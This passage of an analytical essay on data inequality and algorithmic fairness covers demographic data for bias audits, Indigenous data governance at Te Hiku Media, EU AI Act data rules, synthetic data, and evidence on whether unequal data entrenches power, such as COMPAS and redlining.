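The best reply to objections against collecting more face images from a group is that police use face recognition anyway, and its errors fall on that group. In January 2020, Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face recognition wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. A more accurate system might have spared him, but greater accuracy can also lead police to run more searches. Suppose 5% of 1,000 searches lead to a wrongful stop, for a total of 50. If a better system halves that rate and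 police then run 3,000 searches, the total rises to 75. A correct match can also harm someone, for example by identifying them at a political protest. Whether the group benefits therefore depends on limits to police use as well as on the error rate.

### Demographic data for fairness tests

To find out whether a system works worse for a group, a developer usually has to know who belongs to it. Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), describe the risks of collecting that information. Somebody may later use it for another purpose or hand it to the authorities. The categories may also fit people badly. A common American method estimates race from surname and postcode, but it can distinguish only the six census categories. A test that uses self-reported race can miss discrimination based on how others see people.

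Their clearest example of reuse is PATTERN, a tool that American federal prisons introduced in 2019 to estimate the risk of reoffending and choose rehabilitation programmes. In March 2020 the government told prisons to use it in deciding whom to send home during the pandemic, though nobody had designed it for that. The example shows how easily an institution can reuse data it already has. But PATTERN's data did not come from a fairness test, so the example is only indirect evidence about data collected for such a test.

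The harm from not collecting data is easier to see. Andrus and Villeneuve describe a cycle in which a company releases a system, individuals report flagrant discrimination, and the company hurriedly patches it, while less obvious problems stay hidden. American states often failed to record the race of Covid patients, which for a time obscured how badly the disease was affecting Black, Latino and Indigenous people. Andrus and Villeneuve recommend using data only in ways people have agreed to and asking for their consent again later. They also point out that interviews and small studies can reveal some unequal treatment without a large database.

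Encryption can reduce the risk further. In multi-party computation, two organisations calculate a result together although neither can read the individual answers. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, describe a version for hiring. If x is the code for an applicant's ethnic group and r is a random number, the two organisations store

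c₁ = x + r and c₂ = x − r, so that x = (c₁ + c₂) ÷ 2.

If an applicant's answer about their group is coded as 3 and the random number used to hide it is 57, the employer stores their sum, 60, and an independent body stores the difference, −54. Neither number alone reveals the answer, but software can combine the two sets of stored numbers to calculate each group's hiring rate. The applicant must trust the independent body, which receives the original answer and splits it.

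Collecting more data works only if people agree to provide it. He and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about schemes that would collect their data to test for fairness. When asked directly, they put the most weight on what information a scheme would collect and how it would protect their privacy. When they chose between hypothetical schemes, the purpose of the fairness test and the payment mattered more. They trusted research centres more than companies and, surprisingly, were more willing to take part when a scheme asked for more data. None of them was giving data to a real employer, so they might be more cautious in practice.

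Another method adds random noise to the published statistics so that nobody can work out any one person's answer from them. He and colleagues cite a study in which fairness measures were reliable with 1,000 people under a moderate amount of noise, but required more than 5,000 when the protection was ten times stronger. Strong protection therefore makes fairness hardest to test for small groups, which often need that protection most.

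### Community control

A contributor's consent leaves open how the whole group will benefit from the data and who decides about later uses. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and activists, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) to answer those questions. Under these principles, an Indigenous people should benefit from data about it and have authority over how that data is used, and outside users have to show how their work supports that people. The principles aren't legally binding, so a community has to put them into contracts and licences to make them enforceable.

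Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, collected speech data because it wanted software that could transcribe its archive of elders speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language. In 2018 it held a competition in which community groups read phrases aloud. Karen Hao's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022), in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that about 2,500 people contributed some 310 hours of speech in ten days. The broadcaster used the recordings to build its own speech recogniser.

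Te Hiku refused to sell recordings to an American company. It considers itself the data's guardian rather than its owner, and it named its licence after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship. Outsiders have to ask for access, which Te Hiku grants for projects that benefit Māori.

| Recordings | Who controls them | Who may use them |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vaani | The Indian Institute of Science and ARTPARK | Anyone who credits the source, including companies |
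| Common Voice (Kinyarwanda) | Nobody after release, since contributors waive their rights | Anyone who agrees not to identify speakers |
| Te Hiku Media | Te Hiku, as guardian | Those to whom Te Hiku gives permission |
| The 2026 coalition | Not yet settled | Any builder, under open licences |

AIKosh's *Vaani (IISc / ARTPARK)*, an entry on the Indian government's data portal, listed the same open terms for Vaani in August 2026.

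Open terms let a small company in Lagos or Patna start without paying for its own recordings, but they also give the largest AI companies the same data for free, and contributors get no share of the profit. Te Hiku's terms preserve bargaining power but leave outside developers with less data, which may mean fewer products in te reo. They also give one organisation considerable authority, and not every Māori speaker will agree with its choices. But its standing with local people was probably one reason so many contributed so quickly, and a foreign company might not have managed that.

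No licence can protect speech that is available elsewhere. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours in te reo Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku collected in its competition. Te Hiku objected that OpenAI had not asked Māori for permission. The coalition's promise of both open licences and "data sovereignty" will run into the same difficulty, because an open licence in the usual sense doesn't let a community refuse some users.

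### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, personal credit scores, decisions on public benefits and some police work. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must look for biases that could lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as in the feedback loops described earlier. They must also identify gaps in the data and ways to address them, and consider where and on whom customers will use the system.

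The law assesses all this against the system's intended purpose. It sets no minimum number of records for any group and doesn't require anyone to build a system for a group that has none.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most of the uses just listed, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but one meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

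Data-protection law normally forbids organisations to process information about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, apart from certain exceptions. The original Act created another exception for developers of high-risk systems who need such data to detect and correct bias. The amendments moved it to the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. A city that buys a tool for scoring permit applications could rely on it, for example. (Sex, age and income are not on the list of specially protected data, so ordinary data-protection rules cover them.)

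The organisation must show that it could not correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must secure the data, restrict access to it, keep it from other parties, record why it was necessary, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. National Law Review reports that the EU's data-protection authorities recommended in January keeping the requirement that such processing be strictly necessary, and the final text keeps that wording.

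The exception already applies, more than a year before the first duties to look for bias take effect. Under the law, the exception does not oblige the organisations it newly covers to look for bias. The ban on access by other parties seems likely to hinder outside auditors, who exposed the errors in face software. After deleting the data, an organisation may also have to ask people for the same information again to check whether a gap has reopened.

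### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is data that software generates to resemble real records. It could in principle fill a gap without exposing anybody. The trouble is that a generator trained on a few real records has only those records to learn from. Suppose a clinic has 50 patients from a small group and 20% of them have a disease. The standard error of that rate is

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50) ≈ 5.7 percentage points.

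If software creates 5,000 patients that resemble these 50, the same formula gives about 0.6 points. But the real uncertainty is as large as before, because the clinic still has information from only 50 people. If those 50 happened to be unusually healthy, the simulated patients will be too.

Synthetic data can help when it brings in knowledge from elsewhere. Graphics software can show the same face under many kinds of light because the physics of light is well understood. A translation model can turn English textbooks into Quechua. The translations supply facts and vocabulary but also repeat the model's mistakes in Quechua. Such data mainly helps reduce the part of the earlier group error formula that other groups' records can also reduce.

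Synthetic data is less suited to testing than to training. A developer who checks a model on generated patients learns whether it agrees with the generator, and both may have the same blind spot. He and colleagues note that differences between synthetic and real users can undermine a fairness test. They also mention "diversity-washing", in which a dataset looks varied but still carries the biases of the original. Training on synthetic data and running the final test on real people avoids the worst of these problems, but requires recruiting those people.

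### Not building the system

Sometimes it is better not to collect the data or build the system. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* argues this about scores that help judges decide whom to jail before trial. Its main objection is that such scores can punish people for correlations and circumstances beyond their control. Most of the debate has been about whether the scores are racially biased, and the paper argues that collecting demographic data to fix the bias would distract from the larger problem.

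If nobody builds a score, judges still decide these cases, with prejudices that are harder to measure, so a score has to be compared with what the court would do without it. The argument for refusing to build a system is stronger when it would create a new power, such as identifying everybody in a crowd.

If one company stops selling face recognition, little may change, because others can keep selling it. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its version, but Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from social media, went on selling to police. A law can bind every supplier. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the untargeted copying of faces from the internet or security camera footage to build recognition databases.

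A developer can also build face recognition for one use and decline to build it for another. Unlocking a phone compares the owner's face with a single stored record, while a police search may compare a face with millions. The same training photographs can improve both, so people who agree to let their photographs be used for phone unlocking need a contract or a law that prevents their use in developing police search.

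## Does unequal data entrench existing power?

Power over a predictive system is the ability to decide what to record, what to predict and what to do with the result. Te Hiku Media makes all three decisions for its Māori speech recogniser. Allegheny County makes all three for its child-welfare score, so parents there have almost no power over it.

The idea that recording is a form of power owes most to Fisher and Streinz (2021), in *Confronting Data Inequality*. They call the ability to decide what becomes data the "power to datafy", and argue that it belongs mainly to whoever controls the phones, sensors, platforms and technical standards that produce data. D'Ignazio and Klein (2020), in *Data Feminism*, use "power" more broadly, to mean the whole arrangement in which some groups have unearned advantages because people like them designed society's systems, while others are disadvantaged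 for the same reason. That definition is less useful for testing whether data entrenches power, because it builds in the assumption that existing systems favour the people who designed them.

A predictive system can reflect an inequality, widen it or entrench it. Suppose the gap in average wealth between two groups changes each decade by the rule

gap next decade = (k + f) × gap now + w,

where k is the share of the gap that would persist anyway, f is the extra share that persists because of the system and its data, and w is any loss that the system adds regardless of the gap's size. The table starts with a gap of 100 and sets k at 0.8.

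| What the system does | Gap after 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects the gap (f = 0, w = 0) | 80 | 51 | 33 |
| Widens it once (w = 20 in the first decade only) | 100 | 64 | 41 |
| Entrenches it (f = 0.15, w = 0) | 95 | 86 | 77 |

The entrenched gap shrinks every decade, so someone who checked only whether it had grown would miss the entrenchment. After ten years it is smaller than the gap that the system widened once, but after fifty years it is nearly twice the size of that gap.

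### The argument in four premises

The case that unequal data entrenches power goes roughly like this:

1. Socially advantaged groups have more data, or more useful data, about them.
2. The available data affects how accurate systems are for a group and which systems anybody builds.
3. Those systems bring gains or burdens large enough to matter.
4. The gains and burdens affect the groups' later advantages and the data available for later systems.

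All four have to be true of the same group in the same field, and the evidence rarely shows that. In genetics, there is strong evidence that scarce data lowers accuracy, but hardly any that the resulting scores improve people's health. In policing, there is some evidence of feedback, but the groups it harms have too many records rather than too few.

Writers who argue that unequal data entrenches power disagree about what the harm is. Lerman (2013), in *Big Data and Its Exclusions*, worries about people whom the data leaves out. He compares an imaginary Manhattan professional, whose phone, bank cards, loyalty cards and toll transponder produce data all day, with an imaginary man in Camden, New Jersey, who works part-time for cash and has no phone, car or computer. If businesses and governments plan from such data, shops may not open in the Camden man's neighbourhood, leaving residents with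 fewer jobs and less choice, and public agencies may overlook his needs. Lerman expects this to "solidify existing inequalities" and create new ones.

Couldry and Mejias (2019) argue in *Making data colonialism liveable* that the harm lies in being captured as data. They claim that companies now appropriate social life through data much as colonial powers appropriated land, and they mean this literally. In their view, connecting the Camden man to the same platforms as the Manhattan professional would extend the problem. They also think that consent, on which European data-protection law relies, can't stop it, and that one person deleting an app matters little. Their theory explains why companies might gain power over everybody, but it does less to explain why one social group should stay ahead of another, since the rich are captured too.

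Fisher and Streinz focus on who controls data. They agree with Lerman that missing data can do harm, but they see "data deserts" as the result of economic and political choices. Filling them with data donated by large companies may reproduce those companies' choices about what was worth recording. They suggest that smaller groups pool their data and bargaining power, and they warn against handing all control to governments.

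These positions are closer in practice than they sound. Lerman proposes a rule that having few records must not deprive anyone of a fair share of public services. He doesn't want everybody recorded equally, and says a law that forced companies to collect everyone's information all the time would be strange. A household survey run by an accountable public agency would probably satisfy all of these writers. A free shopping app that tracked the residents of Camden might satisfy Lerman in part, but not Couldry and Mejias.

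### Whether data follows advantage

Powerful people often leave fewer records than poor people do. In Allegheny County, poor families have thicker files than better-off families. The tax agency has better records of a cleaner's wages than of a plumber's cash income, and French judges persuaded parliament to ban the use of their names in profiling.

The premise is stronger as a claim about control over data. Advantaged people have more say over which records exist and what others may do with them. *Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach*, the second chapter of D'Ignazio and Klein's book, illustrates this with two maps of Detroit. The first, from 1939, rated neighbourhoods by the risk of lending there and put every Black neighbourhood in the red, high-risk zone. The second, from 1971, showed where white commuters driving through the city had run over Black children. On one corner, drivers had killed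 six children in six months. Nobody had published even basic information about the deaths, so the organiser Gwendolyn Warren, who led the project, cultivated political contacts to get the details from the police. Black residents had to compile their own data to show a danger to their children, although the city's lenders had data on Black neighbourhoods when they wanted to avoid losses.

American records on childbirth partly fit a similar pattern. In 2018 the United States had no national system for tracking complications in pregnancy and childbirth, according to D'Ignazio and Klein, although Black women were over three times as likely as white women to die from them. It did have systems for tracking heart attacks, hip replacements and teenage pregnancy. The missing data concerned mothers of every race and income, so race alone can't explain why it was missing. And the country presumably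 tracked teenage pregnancies because other people saw them as a problem, not because teenage mothers had influence.

Even well-off people have limited control over their own records. Lerman's Manhattan professional would have to rebuild her daily life, and probably move, to produce much less data. Advantaged people therefore seem to control a few records that could harm them, such as those of business income or a judge's rulings, but to have much less control over their ordinary digital traces. Poor people also leave more of these traces than they did when Lerman wrote. Only 39% of the world's population used the internet in 2013, and he expected the differences between regions to shrink.

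### Models trained on everybody's data

With general-purpose models, how well a system serves a group could depend less on that group's own data. A language model that learned arithmetic mostly from English can also do it in Swahili, and adapting a large model to a new task takes far fewer records than training one from scratch.

Several writers reply that such models shift power without distributing it more widely. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that deep learning's need for large data sets and computing power favours large companies. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) adds that a model which works across many tasks gives whoever controls it influence over more areas of life. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that concentrated ownership of data and models could reduce upward mobility, and expects a large gap to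 remain between private and open models.

These are arguments rather than measurements, and the last is now dated. Developers have since released much stronger models that anyone can download, so a ministry or clinic can run one itself and adapt it with its own records, although it had no say in the original training data. The reply also supports a different claim, that a few companies gain power over everyone else, which could happen even if every social group were equally well served.

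*Should attention be all we need?* also argues that when many organisations use the same model, a person may meet the same arbitrary decision everywhere. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is about one in ten million. If they all use one model that gives the same answer each time, the chance is 20%, even though the average error rate is the same. A group for which the model errs slightly more often would have more members whom every employer rejects, and those people could not build the work history that might change the next prediction.

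The example is an extreme case. In reality, employers' mistakes are never fully independent, because human recruiters share prejudices. Employers using the same model may also give it different instructions. Still, the example suggests that general-purpose models can lower a group's average error while making the remaining errors harder to escape.

### What the system replaces

A system that works worse for one group may still serve that group better than a biased official did, or better than no service. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a disease. Doctors working alone detect it in 60 members of group A and 40 members of group B. Software trained mostly on group A raises those numbers to 90 and 50. The gap doubles from 20 people to 40, but withdrawing the software would leave the disease undetected in 10 more members of group B.

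That assumes there is treatment for everyone diagnosed. If the clinic has only 100 places, it could treat all 100 people the doctors found, including 40 from group B. With the software, it has 140 patients for the same 100 places. If it chooses among them by lottery, about 64 places go to group A and 36 to group B, so fewer people in group B get treatment even though the software detects more illness among them. Unequal accuracy is therefore most likely to hurt the worse-served group when people compete for something scarce, such as loans, jobs or hospital places.

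Many well-known audits of predictive systems don't make this comparison with earlier practice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. *Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach* describes how the reporters compared the scores of about 10,000 defendants in one Florida county with what they did over two years. After the analysis adjusted for criminal history, age, sex and later offences, Black defendants were 77% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score for violent reoffending. The software also more often wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk and white defendants low-risk.

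Some difference in these errors is hard to avoid when recorded reoffending rates differ between groups, for the same reason that an imperfect credit score can't pass every test of bias. More importantly, the reporters compared scores with outcomes, not with what judges would have decided without the scores. Their work is good evidence that the burden of errors was unequal, but it can't show whether COMPAS made bail and sentencing more or less unequal than before.

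A related finding was that a woman labelled high-risk was about as likely to reoffend as a man labelled medium-risk, because women reoffend less often than men. A judge who took the label at face value would treat the woman too harshly, even if the prediction behind it was accurate.

Surveillance can also burden people when no prediction is wrong. Kalluri and colleagues cite research holding that the mere possibility of being watched can make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves. They also found that most computer-vision papers cited in any patent had been cited in a surveillance patent, although they defined surveillance broadly. This held across institutions, countries and subfields, not just in a few specialised laboratories. The comparison with a biased official is less persuasive here, because no official had this power before.

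### Better predictions or more places

In some services, more places, staff or money would help people more than better predictions. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, worked out when this is so. They imagine an agency that wants to find the worst-off people in a population, such as those who will be out of work longest. The agency can examine only a limited share of the population, so it examines those a model ranks as most at risk. They measure its success by the share of the worst-off it reaches.

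Their main tool is the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = (gain from examining more people) ÷ (gain from predicting better).

The numerator is the gain from raising capacity by a small amount, such as one percentage point. The denominator is the gain from raising R², the share of variation in the outcome that the model explains, by the same amount. An agency should add capacity if the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of improving the predictions, is less than the ratio. If the ratio is 2, for example, adding capacity is the better choice as long as it costs less than twice as much as improving the predictions.

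The table applies their formula to an agency looking for the worst-off fifth of a population. It assumes that outcomes and errors follow bell curves.

| Variation explained by the model | Worst-off people found, examining 20% | Examining 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 52% |
| 25% | 44% | 69% |
| 45% | 54% | 80% |

If an agency can examine 20% of the population and its model explains 25% of the variation (an R² of 0.25), doubling its capacity raises the share of the target group it finds from 44% to 69%. Raising R² by the same 20 percentage points increases that share only to 54%. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that small increases in capacity do at least as well as equal improvements in R² when the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation, the target group is between 3% and half of the population, and the agency can't examine more people than the group contains. Better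 prediction matters most when a model explains almost nothing or is already nearly perfect.

They then tested this on German employment records covering 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on spells that began in 2010 and 2011 to predict how many days a new jobseeker would be out of work, up to two years, and ran the final test on spells that began in 2015. The model explained 15% of the variation, which is typical of attempts to predict people's lives.

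About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. An employment office would have found 28% of these cases by examining a tenth of jobseekers and 56% by examining a quarter. To find at least three-quarters, it would have had to examine roughly 40% of jobseekers, about 25 percentage points more than the 15% who were at high risk. With a model this weak, extra capacity to examine jobseekers again did more than an equal improvement in R² across most of the range. Using a much simpler model that fitted on one sheet of paper reduced the share of high-risk jobseekers found by only 1% to 8%.

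This weakens the argument that unequal data entrenches power, because it suggests that accuracy often isn't what limits a service. The budget sets the number of places, and whoever sets the budget has power over what happens after the prediction. But the study counts how many people the agency finds, not how many it gets back to work. It also assumes that examining somebody unnecessarily does no harm, which may be true of an offer of training but isn't true of a fraud investigation.

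Extra capacity also doesn't necessarily close a gap between groups. Suppose the model explains 25% of the variation in one group and 5% in another, because the second group has worse data, and the agency examines the same share of each. If it can examine 20%, it finds 44% of the worst-off in the first group and 29% in the second. If it can examine 40%, it finds 69% and 52%. Both groups gain a great deal, but the gap grows slightly. The second group is also close to the point where a model explains almost nothing, so better data about it would be worth more than the study's average result suggests. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues mention such uneven improvements as a subject for further work, but didn't test them.

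### What would show entrenchment

The last premise is that gains and burdens return as new advantages and new data. Simulations show how that could happen, but not how much of a real gap it explains. Groups that have little data usually have little money too. Molamohammadi, Le Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Interconnected Axes of Heterogeneity in Machine Learning*, argue that data, resources and values affect one another and together concentrate power. If so, a gap could last because of money, with unequal data merely accompanying it. In the rule for the wealth gap, k would then be high and f close to zero.

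To separate the effect of unequal data from the effect of existing wealth, a researcher needs a change in data or predictions that wasn't caused by the groups' wealth, a comparison group that the change didn't affect, and enough time to see whether the difference lasts. The researcher also has to check in the later data whether the effect persisted through the records rather than in some other way.

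Redlining, the American practice of refusing mortgages to whole neighbourhoods, comes closest to such a test. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded neighbourhoods by lending risk on maps like the one of Detroit. *Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach* says that although discrimination predated the maps, denying loans in the red areas made existing inequalities worse. However, the agency drew its lines where neighbourhoods already differed, so a gap that appears today might have existed without the maps.

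*The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) estimates the maps' effects in two ways. It compares neighbourhoods on either side of the maps' lines with similar pairs that no line separated, and it compares cities just above and below the population cutoff that determined which cities the agency mapped. Both comparisons suggest that the maps reduced home ownership, house values and rents, and increased segregation, in later decades. This is evidence that a crude prediction applied to whole neighbourhoods can prolong disadvantage.

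Other historians of the period dispute how the maps could have had that effect. In *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2022) found that the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, was avoiding poor urban neighbourhoods, where most Black city-dwellers lived, before the maps existed. It used its own methods and block-by-block data, and the pattern of loans it insured changed little after the maps appeared. If that is right, the exclusion was still partly based on data, but the maps may get too much of the blame.

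Neither study settles the argument about unequal data. Lenders and officials in the 1930s had enough information about Black neighbourhoods to find and exclude them, so redlining is evidence about who controls predictions and what they do with them, rather than about missing records. The studies also don't trace whether lower house values and fewer mortgages made the same neighbourhoods look riskier in later lending data, though that seems likely.

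Disadvantaged groups can sometimes use data to challenge existing power. ProPublica's work on COMPAS led a New York City council member to propose a law on the city's algorithms. The law passed in 2018 and created a task force. But D'Ignazio and Klein point out that institutions can keep asking for more proof. In Mexico, María Salguero's maps of murdered women, together with official commissions and international court rulings, have not led the government to take comprehensive action.

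Field studies of newer systems follow people for much shorter periods. The Urban Institute's trial of rent reporting, for example, left its comparison group's rent unreported for only four months. A longer trial could report rent for randomly chosen tenants and leave a comparison group's rent unreported for several years, if those tenants agreed. Researchers could then check whether the first group bought more homes, took out cheaper loans and built fuller credit files, and whether lenders' later predictions about them became more accurate. If the early differences between the groups faded once everyone's rent was reported, thin credit files would have delayed some tenants without entrenching their disadvantage.
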